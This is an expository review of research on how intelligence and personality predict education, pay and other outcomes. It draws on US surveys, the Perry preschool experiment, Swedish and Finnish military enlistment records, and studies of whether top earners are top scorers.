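In *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence*, Zisman and Ganzach (2022) reanalysed the NLSY79 and MIDUS and added four surveys. Three were American: a later youth survey (NLSY97), Add Health (which began with adolescents) and a study of Wisconsin school leavers. The fourth was the German part of an international survey of adult skills. Zisman and Ganzach measured personality by the Big Five throughout and looked only at education, school grades and pay. The table shows the percentage of variance each predictor explained without controls.

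| Survey | People | Education: intelligence | Education: Big Five | Pay: intelligence | Pay: Big Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLSY79 | 5,594 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 14.8 | 2.2 |
| NLSY97 | 2,962 | 32.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Add Health | 3,553 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| MIDUS | 2,240 | 30.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Wisconsin | 7,646 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Germany | 3,605 | 16.8 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
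| Average | | 23.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

In the three surveys with school grades, intelligence explained 22.9 per cent of the variance on average and personality 2.4 per cent. The averages for pay correspond to correlations of about 0.28 for intelligence and 0.20 for personality, a much smaller gap than in education. The German survey tested adults aged 16 to 65, most of whom had finished school. Extra schooling may have raised their literacy and numeracy scores, which could explain part of the gap in education.

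### Which tests count as intelligence tests

Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries, three of the four researchers who wrote the original 2016 paper, replied to Zisman and Ganzach in *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"* (2022). They objected to using the AFQT as a measure of intelligence. They had argued in 2016 that achievement tests predict outcomes well because these tests also capture personality, so they would expect a strong result for the AFQT. They called the ranking of personality above IQ a "side-result", although they had stated it in the abstract of the 2016 paper.

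The table allows a rough check of their objection. Without the two youth surveys that used the AFQT and the German survey of literacy and numeracy, intelligence explains an average of 20.8 per cent of the variance in education and personality explains 6.8 per cent. For pay, the figures are 6.0 and 5.1 per cent. Intelligence still predicts education much better than personality does, but its advantage in predicting pay almost disappears. The surveys differ in other ways too, so the choice of test may not explain this change. When Zisman and Ganzach replaced the AFQT in the NLSY79 with the IQ scores that Borghans and colleagues had used, they got similar results.

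Those IQ scores are open to the same objection as the AFQT. Salkever (2015), responding to an earlier paper by the same economists, had already argued that the NLSY79's "IQ" data did not come from true intelligence tests. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up by learning. Golsteyn and colleagues regard the Raven test of abstract patterns as one of the purest measures of intelligence. Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, replied that such tests cover only fluid intelligence, and that psychologists generally count vocabulary and general knowledge as part of intelligence too. He added that a good memory or quick thinking could also explain why some people learn more than their Raven scores suggest. Borghans and colleagues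 had not measured these abilities, so they could not be sure that the difference was due to personality.

No test in this dispute completely separates ability from motivation, because even an abstract test takes effort. Borghans and colleagues cite Carmit Segal's finding that incentives raised the IQ test scores of less conscientious men. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) points out that a person taking a test to get into the army may try harder than someone answering a survey.

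### How the choice of personality measures, outcomes and controls matters

The personality measures differed even more than the cognitive ones. In the British study, teachers had rated the children's antisocial behaviour, disorganisation and neuroticism. Zisman and Ganzach left that study out because it lacked the Big Five. In the surveys they used, people described themselves in questionnaires of 10 to 25 items. Stankov found that, on average across the six surveys, only openness had a correlation above 0.10 with education, and none of the five traits had one above 0.10 with pay.

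Short personality questionnaires have an average reliability of about 0.7, compared with about 0.9 for the cognitive tests. If the five traits are roughly independent, dividing each share of variance by the reliability of its measure gives a rough correction for this difference. After the correction, intelligence explains about 8.7 per cent of the variance in pay and personality 5.6 per cent, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6. Zisman and Ganzach made a similar correction and also found that noise did not account for most of the gap. But they accepted that self-descriptions may poorly capture the parts of personality that bring success, and that interviews and ratings by colleagues predict success at work better than self-descriptions do. In Sweden, military psychologists' interview ratings of conscripts predict later earnings.

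Borghans and colleagues had also included depression, life satisfaction and self-rated health, which personality predicted well. Zisman and Ganzach excluded these outcomes because people's habits in answering questions can inflate the link between two self-reports. The choice was defensible, but it left out some of the things people want most from life, so the result supports a claim about education and pay rather than about life outcomes in general.

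Controls matter because personality differs between groups that earn different amounts. In MIDUS, women scored higher on agreeableness than men and earned less. Agreeableness correlated at -0.13 with income, but the correlation among people of the same sex is about -0.05, calculated from the correlations that Zisman and Ganzach report. Wisconsin was the only survey in which personality predicted pay better than intelligence did, and controlling for sex, family background and intelligence eliminated that lead. Controlling for family background also reduced the share of variation in pay that intelligence explained, because children from better-off families tend to score higher.

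Two estimates of how well intelligence predicts pay in MIDUS differ widely, and the difference remains unexplained. Borghans and colleagues found that intelligence explained 1.8 per cent of the variance in pay and personality 5.0 per cent. Zisman and Ganzach tried to repeat the analysis exactly and got 9.1 per cent for intelligence and 4.9 per cent for personality. They ruled out the few extra high earners in their sample as the cause, and wrote to Borghans twice but got no answer. The published reply did not address the difference. If the 1.8 per cent figure is right, personality would explain more of the variance in pay than intelligence, by 5.1 per cent to 3.6 on average, across the three surveys that used neither the AFQT nor the German literacy and numeracy tests, though intelligence would still explain more in Add Health. The evidence that intelligence is the better predictor is therefore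 much stronger for education than for pay.

### What happened to the Perry children

None of these surveys can show that personality causes success, because a good upbringing might produce both. An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation. The best-known one, the Perry programme, began at a preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1960s. Researchers took black children with low IQ scores from poor families and randomly assigned 58 to the preschool and 65 to a control group. Most of the preschool group attended for two years from age three, for two and a half hours each weekday. Teachers encouraged the children to plan their activities and settle quarrels, and visited their mothers every week.

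At age four, boys in the programme had an average IQ of 94.9, compared with 83.1 in the control group. By age 10 the boys who had attended scored 83.7 and the others 86.0. Girls kept a lead of 5 points, which was only borderline significant. Yet Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Through Which an Influential Early Childhood Program Boosted Adult Outcomes*, found large differences decades later:

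| Outcome | Programme | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Men's monthly income at 27 (2006 dollars) | 2,310 | 1,430 |
| Men in work at 40 | 70% | 50% |
| Men's average arrests by 40 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| Women's average felony arrests by 40 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Both boys and girls who attended also did better on achievement tests at 14, by 0.57 SD and 0.81 SD.

Heckman and colleagues then estimated how much of each effect came from changes in children's skills. They considered cognition, motivation at school, and what psychologists call externalising behaviour, which means aggression and rule-breaking. Their method splits the effect of the programme on an adult outcome as follows:

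effect of programme = Σⱼ (change in skill j × effect of skill j on the outcome) + remainder

A skill explains part of the programme's effect only if the programme changed the skill and the skill affects the outcome. If the programme improved behaviour by half a point, for example, and each point meant two fewer arrests, better behaviour would account for one fewer arrest. Better behaviour explained 20 to 60 per cent of the programme's effects on men's crime and about 40 to 60 per cent of those on women's. It explained only about 20 per cent of the effects on men's income at 27 and employment at 40.

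Changes in IQ explained very little of the programme's effects because the programme did not raise boys' IQ for long. Men with higher early cognitive scores still earned more at 27 and were more likely to have a job at 40. Perry is therefore good evidence that a programme can improve adult lives without a lasting rise in childhood IQ, but weak evidence about whether IQ or behaviour matters more.

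Random assignment shows that the programme caused the better outcomes, but estimating how much each skill contributed requires assumptions about skills that nobody measured. The preschool may also have changed how parents treated their children. Heckman and Karapakula (2019), in *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, concluded that better home environments and closer attachment to parents were an important source of the benefits.

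Critics have long questioned how much anyone can conclude from a sample of 123 children. Heckman and colleagues used methods suited to small samples and adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. However, they assumed that the programme could not do harm and used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant benefit. Even with one-sided tests, the result for men's total arrests narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

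*The Lasting Effects of Early Childhood Education* (García, Heckman and Ronda, 2021) reports from later data that the programme improved cognition through age 54, which complicates the account of fading IQ gains. If this improvement is real, some of the benefits in adult life may have come through cognitive ability after all.

Preschool trials today often find smaller effects, partly because children in the control group usually attend another preschool. But an American trial called REDI found a similar pattern. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* (2025) reports that gains in vocabulary and early reading skills faded after the children started school, while the social and emotional benefits lasted until the end of elementary school.

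### Dropouts who pass the graduates' test

Americans who drop out of high school can earn a certificate officially equivalent to a diploma by passing a set of achievement tests, the GED. In *The Importance of Noncognitive Skills* (2001), Heckman and Rubinstein used the NLSY79 to compare certificate holders with high school graduates who had not gone to college. The two groups had similar AFQT scores, but the certificate holders earned less. They even earned less than other dropouts with the same scores.

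Heckman and Rubinstein argued that certificate holders were as bright as graduates but less persistent and reliable. This fits the finding that certificate holders were more likely to use drugs, skip school and fight as teenagers. Their explanation also limits the argument that achievement tests capture personality, since the AFQT did not measure whatever held these people back. But the certificates were not assigned at random. Illness, pregnancy or trouble at home can lead people to drop out and also reduce their earnings, and employers may see the certificate as a sign that an applicant once dropped out.

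### Self-control in the Dunedin children

*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) reports on 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. The researchers combined ratings of self-control made between the ages of 3 and 11 by observers, teachers, parents and the children themselves. Among the fifth with the least self-control, 43 per cent had a criminal conviction by age 32, compared with 13 per cent of the fifth with the most. About 32 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second had incomes below NZ$20,000 a year. Outcomes improved steadily across the whole range of self-control, which still predicted them after the researchers allowed for IQ and the parents' social class.

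To test whether upbringing explained the link, the researchers compared about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. At 12, the twin who had shown less self-control at five was more likely to smoke, behave antisocially and do badly at school. Growing up in the same home cannot explain that difference. Genetic differences could, because non-identical twins share only about half of the genetic variation between people. The comparison also stopped at 12, so it did not test the link with adult income.

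### What shrank on re-examination

Two popular ideas about persistence and self-control have held up less well. The first is "grit", which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues introduced in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with 66,807 people and estimated a correlation of 0.18 between grit and academic performance, which means grit explains about 3 per cent of the variance. Grit also correlated at 0.84 with conscientiousness, so it was largely a new name for an established trait. The perseverance part of grit still helped to predict academic performance after controlling for conscientiousness, but sticking to the same interests added little.

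The other idea came from Walter Mischel's delay-of-gratification test, in which a young child can eat one treat now or wait to get two. In his follow-up studies, children who had waited longer later did much better on college entrance tests, but some of the strongest correlations came from only a few dozen children at a preschool at Stanford University. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used data on 918 children from a wider range of families and concentrated on those whose mothers had no college degree. Among them, waiting time at age four predicted achievement at 15, but about half as strongly as in the earlier studies. Controlling for family background, the home environment and early cognitive ability reduced the link by two-thirds. These controls may remove part of self-control's own effect, since self-control could help a young child to learn. Links with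 behaviour at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant.

Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 of the children to age 26. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with education, and almost none of its links with adult outcomes remained significant after controls. The results may differ from Dunedin's partly because the studies measured self-control differently. How long a child waits during a few minutes alone with a marshmallow depends on hunger and trust in the experimenter, whereas the Dunedin researchers averaged ratings from many people over eight years.

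## Swedish military records and later earnings

The dispute over personality and pay is hard to settle partly because the surveys relied on short questionnaires in which people described themselves. Swedish military records avoid this problem because, for decades, nearly every young man in Sweden took a cognitive test and talked to a psychologist before his military service. Economists have linked the results of both to tax and wage records from about twenty years later.

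### The test and the interview

Enlistment took two days, usually in the year a man turned 18 or 19, and included a medical examination and fitness tests. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) describes the procedure for men born between 1965 and 1974. The cognitive test had four parts of 40 questions each, in which the men followed complicated written instructions, picked synonyms, matched drawings of unfolded metal sheets to solid objects, and solved illustrated technical problems. The military converted the total into a stanine, a nine-point scale with 5 in the middle, on which two points equal about one standard deviation. About 4 per cent of men are meant to get a 9, and the scale does not distinguish between them, which limits its use in studies of the top 1 per cent of earners.

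The interview lasted about 25 minutes and followed a manual that set the topics but not the exact questions. The psychologist judged how well the man would cope with military service and, in the extreme case, war, and rated him on the same nine-point scale. High ratings went to men who took responsibility, showed initiative, persisted, stayed emotionally stable and got on with others. Social skill counted because military psychologists believed that soldiers break down in combat mainly when their group falls apart. Wanting to serve did not raise a man's rating. The military preferred interviews to questionnaires partly because an intelligent psychopath could work out which answers on a questionnaire would get him a command.

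The exact criteria are secret, but manuals from before 1969 are now public. According to the article's *Web Appendix (B-F)* (2010), interviewers using these manuals were told to cover school, work, leisure, home life and emotional stability. They had to ask each man how often he drank and what he thought of his ability to lead a group of his peers. The manuals were for a separate rating of leadership, so later interviews may have differed.

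A low score on either measure did not excuse a man from service, which removed one reason to fail on purpose.

### What else the interview rating may reflect

The test scores and interview ratings have a correlation of 0.39. One reason is that the psychologists saw each man's test score before they met him. Lindqvist and Vestman estimated that, among men who answered the test equally well, an extra point on the test score raised the interview rating by about 0.11 points. This effect alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.11. The test scores may also partly reflect motivation, as Borghans and colleagues argued achievement test scores do.

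The psychologists also saw school grades and the answers to 70 or 80 questions about friends, family and hobbies, so they may have given better ratings to boys from stable or prosperous homes. Health may also have influenced the interview ratings, since the military's health categories explain 24 per cent of their variance and only 5 per cent of the variance in test scores. However, controlling for health barely changed how well the ratings predicted wages.

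The interview ratings are noisier than the test scores. When 30 psychologists listened to recordings of 30 interviews, their ratings had a correlation of 0.85. Lindqvist and Vestman used data on twins to estimate a reliability of 0.70 for the interview rating and 0.87 for the test. Later estimates based on brothers were lower, at 0.50 and 0.73.

### Wages in 2006

Lindqvist and Vestman studied 14,703 men from a representative sample of the Swedish population. The men were in their thirties or early forties in 2006, the year of the wage data. The main analysis left out men born abroad, students, farm workers and the self-employed, though adding the last three groups gave similar results. The basic model was:

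log wage = β₁ × test score + β₂ × interview rating + controls + error

Both scores are in standard deviations (SDs). β₁ is roughly the proportional difference in wages between men who differ by one SD on the test but have the same interview rating, and β₂ is the equivalent for the interview. The controls include birth year, region, parents' income and whether the man stayed in school past the compulsory years. The table gives the results in log points, which are close to percentages.

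| Analysis | One SD higher test score | One SD higher interview rating |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| With controls for education and experience | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Basic model, corrected for noise | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| With both changes | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Each score without the other | 10.4 | 9.2 |

The test score predicts wages better than the interview rating in the basic model. The interview rating predicts them better after controlling for education, because the test score is almost four times as strong a predictor of a university degree. But cognitive ability raises pay partly through education, so this control removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Correcting for measurement error is easier to defend, and it makes the two scores about equally predictive. The test score may therefore do better in the basic model because it measures cognitive ability more accurately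 than the interview measures broader traits.

In the last row, wages are about 0.32 SD higher for each SD on the test and about 0.28 SD higher for each SD on the interview. In Zisman and Ganzach's six surveys, pay correlated about 0.28 with intelligence and 0.20 with the Big Five. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a psychologist's rating captures more of what employers pay for than a short questionnaire does. Some of that advantage may arise because the psychologist knew the test score and school grades.

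Wages rose more steeply with test scores towards the top of the scale. Lindqvist and Vestman's fitted curve associates an extra SD on the test with about 6 per cent higher wages for a man one SD below average and about 12 per cent for a man one SD above. Wages rose with the interview rating at about the same rate at every level. The increase in wages with each score was also larger among men who did well on the other.

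The relative importance of the test and the interview differed between occupations. Among skilled workers with similar education, one SD on the test was associated with 5.6 per cent higher pay, and one SD on the interview with 4.6 per cent. Among unskilled workers the figures were 1.4 and 2.7 per cent. Managers had the highest average interview ratings, and the interview also seemed to matter more than the test for their pay (4.8 per cent against 3.9), but with only 978 managers in the sample, that gap could easily be due to chance. The test's advantage among skilled workers is also uncertain, because men choose their occupations partly by what they are good at. When Lindqvist and Vestman adjusted for this, the two scores had similar effects on skilled workers' pay.

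### Unemployment and low earnings

The interview rating was clearly the better predictor of whether a man had work. In 2006, 9.2 per cent of the sample received unemployment support, and 12.6 per cent received some form of support for people without work, including disability insurance and social welfare.

| Outcome in 2006 | One SD higher test score | One SD higher interview rating |
|---|---|---|
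| Chance of receiving unemployment support | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Chance of receiving any such support | −2.3 points | −4.2 points |
| Annual earnings (kronor) | +32,800 | +37,100 |

Among men who lost their jobs, those with an interview rating one standard deviation higher found work about ten days sooner. The test score made no clear difference.

The two scores affect low and high earnings differently, which average earnings don't show. Lindqvist and Vestman estimated how each point of the earnings distribution would change if every man's score rose by one SD. At the tenth percentile, where men earned 123,300 kronor a year, this rise in the interview rating would add 52,640 kronor, or 43 per cent. That is between two and a half and four times the effect of the test score, depending on the controls. Above the median, the test score had the larger effect. Among men with high interview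 ratings, the test score made no difference to their chance of being in the bottom tenth of earners.

Lindqvist and Vestman concluded that men need a certain level of non-cognitive ability to avoid failure at work, while cognitive ability matters at least as much for success. A single correlation between a trait and earnings would not show this difference. They suggested that poor non-cognitive skills may be linked to unemployment because employers don't think men with those skills are worth the minimum wage that Swedish unions negotiate, or because these men hold out for higher pay. The first explanation depends on Swedish institutions. Cognitive ability also varies less among Swedes than among Americans, which could make the test score look less important for employment than it would in the United States.

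### The rising return to non-cognitive ability

Lindqvist and Vestman's results cover a single year. In *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill*, Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2022) used the same military records to follow changes between 1992 and 2013. The extra pay associated with one SD higher non-cognitive ability roughly doubled over that period, while the extra pay for cognitive ability was fairly stable and then fell modestly during the 2000s.

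An earlier version, *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018), compared men aged 38 to 42 in each year and corrected both scores for noise. In the private sector, one SD on the interview was associated with about 7 per cent higher earnings in 1992 and 14 per cent in 2013. For the test, the figure stayed between 11 and 13 per cent, falling by almost 2 percentage points after 2000. Most of the increase for the interview rating came in the second half of the 1990s. It occurred in the same years for three different age groups, so a change in the labour market probably caused it, rather than something peculiar to men born at a certain time.

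Over the whole period, age and year alone explained 18 per cent of the variance in wages at around age 40. Adding the two scores from age 18 raised this to 41 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when seven levels of education were added instead. More than half of the variance remained unexplained in both cases.

The increase was concentrated among well-paid men. In the *Online Appendix for "The Rising Return to Non-cognitive Skill"* (2020), Edin and colleagues report that it occurred almost entirely among white-collar workers. A one-SD higher interview score raised a man's chance of being in the top tenth of wages by almost 3 percentage points more at the end of the period than at the start. The effect of a one-SD higher cognitive test score shrank by 2.5 points. For the chance of becoming a manager, the effect of the interview score grew by about 1.5 points and that of the test score shrank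 by about the same amount.

### How much came from changing occupations

Edin and colleagues compared men within the same industry, firm or occupation to see where the increase came from. Between 1995 and 2010 the return to the interview rating rose by 5.2 percentage points overall, but by only 2.5 points among men in the same occupation (of about 110). About half of the increase therefore came from differences between occupations, as men with high ratings increasingly worked in the better-paid ones. Differences between firms explained less of it, since the return still rose by 3.6 points among men at the same firm.

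Men with high ratings moved towards abstract work, such as analysis and management, and away from routine jobs. This shift alone does not explain why employers began to pay more for their skills. If such men had become scarcer, their pay would have risen while each type of job employed fewer of them, whereas greater demand from employers would have raised both their pay and their employment.

Edin and colleagues favour the second explanation, rising demand. The return to the interview rating minus the return to the test score rose by 2.4 points more in the most abstract occupations than in the least abstract ones. Among men in the most abstract occupations, interview ratings also rose relative to test scores, by 0.14 SD more than among men in the least abstract ones.

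The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on who does which job. The online appendix reports correlations across occupations over a slightly longer period. The correlation between how abstract an occupation was and the change in its workers' relative skills was 0.39, but the correlation with the change in their relative return was only 0.11. The correlation between the two changes was just 0.03. Noisy estimates for small occupations would weaken these correlations, but the results give little direct support to the claim that pay and numbers rose together.

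### Offshoring and computers

Edin and colleagues tested two possible reasons for rising demand. The first is offshoring, because a firm that moves part of its production abroad needs people who can coordinate the sites, while foreign engineers start to compete with Swedish ones. The second is information technology, because computers can replace analytical work more easily than work that depends on dealing with people. David Deming had used similar arguments to explain rising pay for social skills in the United States.

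To study offshoring, the researchers compared manufacturing industries whose imports of components grew quickly with those whose imports grew slowly. They estimated that where these imports grew quickly, the relative return rose by an extra half a percentage point in occupations one SD easier to move abroad. To study information technology, they compared industries across the private sector by how fast their IT investment grew. Where it grew quickly, the relative return rose by an extra 0.9 percentage points in occupations one SD more abstract, though in the fullest model this result narrowly missed the 5 per cent threshold for significance. Both results fit the proposed explanations, but they come from comparing industries, so they don't show how much of the economy-wide increase either cause produced.

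### Whether the traits cause the higher pay

All these estimates are predictive rather than causal, because controlling for parents' income and marriage leaves out much of what a family passes on, including contacts, manners and genes. Lindqvist and Vestman found that adding school grades and the type of secondary course reduced the estimated effect of the test score on wages from 8.9 to 2.3 per cent, but that of the interview rating only from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent. The interview therefore measured more than success at school. The drop for the test score is harder to interpret, because cognitive ability helps people get good grades.

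Military service may itself have raised some men's pay. About a third of those enlisted trained as squad or platoon leaders, and the scores partly determined who did. Controlling for the type of service reduced the effects of both scores on wages. Lindqvist and Vestman thought it reduced them too much, because a high scorer who did not become a leader may have been unwilling to take responsibility.

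The evidence that fits the main results least well comes from 701 pairs of twins, whom Lindqvist and Vestman used only to estimate reliability. Among non-identical twins, the brother with an interview rating one SD higher earned about 36,600 kronor more a year, much the same as in the main sample. Among identical twins, the difference was only 2,300 kronor. A test score one SD higher went with 14,800 kronor more a year in non-identical pairs and 6,800 more in identical pairs.

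Lindqvist and Vestman attributed the drop to noise, since identical twins are so alike that much of the difference between their ratings is error. But for noise to explain the drop in the interview rating's effect, one SD of true ability would have to be worth about 97,000 kronor a year. In the full sample, the estimate for the rating on its own was 47,000 kronor, before any correction for noise. A simpler explanation is that some genes affect the rating and earnings separately, in which case improving the trait would raise pay by less than the main results suggest. The twin sample is also small enough that the drop could be partly due to chance.

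The records cover only men, because service was not compulsory for women. Edin and colleagues therefore used brothers' scores as a proxy for their sisters'. Women's estimated return to non-cognitive ability was lower than men's, but it rose by 4 to 5 points over the same period. Brothers and sisters are only moderately alike, so these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how similar they are.

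### Wages after 2013 and the effect of AI

Edin and colleagues extended their estimates to 2017 but trusted the later years less because the share of 38-year-old men with complete scores fell from 88 per cent in 2013 to 79 per cent in 2017, with the largest losses among the low-paid. In the whole group aged 38 to 42, the returns to cognitive and non-cognitive ability both fell by about a point. Among men aged 41 and 42, whose records were still nearly complete, the return to non-cognitive ability held steady while the return to cognitive ability continued to fall.

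Employers may value some cognitive skills as much as before, or more, even when the return to the total test score falls modestly. In *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022) used Swedish enlistment tests and tax records and found that the return to logical reasoning rose relative to the return to vocabulary.

These wage data end before today's AI systems arrived. Newer research on AI and work is only indirectly relevant, because it covers jobs, hiring or schooling rather than workers' test scores. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), for instance, estimates each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much AI could affect its tasks. It reports that jobs with at least moderate exposure rely most on writing, reading, critical thinking and speaking. If AI makes those skills cheaper, the return to cognitive ability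 could fall further. But workers whose tasks are exposed may also become more productive and earn more.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) infers from share prices which occupations investors expect AI to help, and finds that they tend to involve communication, persuasion and coordination. Gains for people with these social skills would continue the Swedish trend, but skills and tasks explain only 2 to 11 per cent of the differences between occupations, and share prices reflect expectations about firms' profits rather than wages.

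Engberg, Hellsten and colleagues (2025) studied Swedish job advertisements from 2014 to 2022 and found that workplaces more exposed to AI hired more people for both AI and non-AI roles. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) is more relevant to pay because it compares the returns to schooling and experience in more and less exposed occupations, before and after generative AI arrived. But schooling is a poor substitute for the enlistment scores, because Swedes with more schooling tend to have both higher test scores and higher interview ratings.

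## Whether the highest earners are the highest scorers

Most studies of test scores and pay look at how much people with different scores went on to earn. Researchers can also use military records to find out how well the highest earners scored when they were young. The two approaches can give very different results because so few people have exceptional scores.

### The plateau in Sweden

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the enlistment test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Average scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reports that the top 1 per cent earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent.

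Keuschnigg and colleagues averaged each man's wages between the ages of 35 and 45, which reduces the effect of a single lucky year. According to washparkprophet (2023), a blog that quotes the study's description of its data, the researchers started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept only the 59,387 who were born in Sweden and had both a test score and a complete 11-year record around the age of 40.

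The top 1 per cent contained about 590 men, and chance could easily move the average score of such a small group by 0.08 SD in either direction. The slight dip at the very top may therefore be due to chance. The plateau is less likely to be, because it covers roughly the best-paid tenth of the sample.

The study also found a similar but weaker levelling off for occupational prestige. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, judges, professors and members of parliament were unrelated to test scores.

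### Luck, family and early success

Keuschnigg and colleagues argued that luck and family resources matter more than ability for extreme success. Their argument draws on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge explains in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. Denrell and Liu gave each simulated person a level of skill, usually close to average, and put everyone through repeated trials in which skill affected the chance of success. When the trials were independent, the number of successes rose in a straight line with skill. When each success made the next one much more likely, the people with the most successes were less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer.

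This happens because the most skilled people would succeed most of the time without an early lucky break, so one adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people gain much more from one, and there are many more of them. Suppose that 20 exceptionally able men each have a 30 per cent chance of reaching a top job, and 1,000 moderately able men each have a 2 per cent chance. On average, 6 exceptionally able men and 20 moderately able ones will reach a top job, even though each exceptionally able man was 15 times as likely to do so.

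If skill and luck both follow bell curves and simply add together, luck does not produce a plateau. Average skill still rises in a straight line with success, but less steeply than it would without luck. A plateau requires something that matters more at the extreme, such as advantages that build on one another.

Bihagen, Nermo and colleagues (2017), in *Elite mobility among college graduated men in Sweden*, found that having relatives in elite positions increased a man's chance of entering one himself. Having a parent at the top of the same organisation also made promotion more likely, while cognitive ability had only a limited effect. The men were all graduates, however, so their scores probably varied less than the whole population's.

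An industry could also flatten the curve by paying its staff more than equally able people earn elsewhere. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* used Swedish and American data to study finance, where wages had risen extraordinarily. It found no evidence that talent in the industry had improved, on average or at the top.

The Swedish curve fits these explanations but does not show which is correct. Keuschnigg and colleagues acknowledged that some very able people may also choose academia, which is neither the best-paid nor the most prestigious field. Low (2023) points out in *You're right* that the study did not account for motivation or social skill. This omission weakens the study's conclusion that there was "no evidence" that men in the best-paid jobs were "more deserving" than men earning half as much. Military psychologists' interview ratings also predict Swedish men's pay, so top earners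 may have stood out in ways the cognitive test did not measure.

### The steeper curve in Finland and Norway

Three weeks after the Swedish study appeared online, the economist Marko Terviö circulated a reply based on Finnish military records, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). He found no plateau. He marked the note "very preliminary", but even the strictest version of his sample contained 336,000 men with a test score and earnings for every year from age 35 to 45.

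The Finnish cognitive test had three parts, covering abstract patterns, words and arithmetic. Conscripts also answered 218 yes-or-no questions about themselves, which the military turned into eight scores for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö combined the parts of each test into a single score, weighting them to give the best straight-line prediction of later earnings.

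Average cognitive scores were roughly flat across the lowest-paid 40 per cent of men, then rose with earnings, more steeply near the top. The average man in the top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points higher than the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. In Sweden, the military's highest score, a 9, became less common among the top 3 per cent of earners, but in Finland the share with the equivalent score kept rising with earnings and reached 29 per cent in the top 1 per cent.

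Non-cognitive scores had nearly the same relation with earnings as cognitive scores did. The two kinds of score had a correlation of only 0.41, so overlap between the men who did well on each test doesn't fully explain the similarity. The similarity suggests that top earners differ from other men about as much in personality and motivation as in cognitive ability. Terviö's weighting may have strengthened the questionnaire's relation with earnings, since he chose the weights using the earnings he wanted to predict, but he weighted the cognitive test the same way.

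Even in Finland, men with very different earnings often had similar cognitive scores. The middle half of scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations among men in the lower half of earners and 0.9 among those at the top. A man who outscored three-quarters of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings would have scored slightly above the median for men at the 80th.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later published a peer-reviewed study, *Steeper at the Top*, which added Norway and covered more than 350,000 men in each country. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released replication files in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar results for the two countries. On average, the top 1 per cent of earners scored 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1 per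 cent. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

The best-paid Finns scored an average of 1 SD above the median, which corresponds to an IQ of about 115, and 71 per cent of them did not have the highest score on the military's scale. These data support a weaker conclusion than the claim that Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, linked to this result, which is that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. The top 1 per cent of earners is also a much larger group than the leading performers in each field.

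### What an ordinary correlation predicts

The level of the Swedish plateau is unsurprising. With bell curves and a straight-line relation, a correlation of 0.375 puts the top 1 per cent of earners 1 SD above the mean on the test, on average. Even 1 SD may overstate how far the top earners were above the other men in the study, who together averaged 5.45 on the enlistment scale, with an SD of 1.98. If Keuschnigg and colleagues measured from the scale's midpoint of 5, their plateau is at about 7, only 0.8 SD above the sample's average. A correlation of 0.3 would be enough to produce that.

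However, if the relation were a straight line, average scores would keep rising with earnings. With a correlation of 0.375, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average 0.48 SD above the mean on the test, and men in the top 1 per cent would average about half an SD more. The observed curve is flat instead, which is the evidence for a plateau.

The same calculation makes the Finnish result look less unusual. People one percentile apart differ much more near the top of a bell curve than in the middle. The 99th percentile is about 1 SD above the 90th, while the 60th is only 0.25 SD above the 50th. A straight-line relation therefore appears to steepen at the top when researchers plot average scores against earnings percentiles. The table compares Terviö's figures with a straight-line relation that has a correlation of 0.4.

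| Position in earnings | Average percentile on the Finnish cognitive test | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1 per cent | 80 | 78 |

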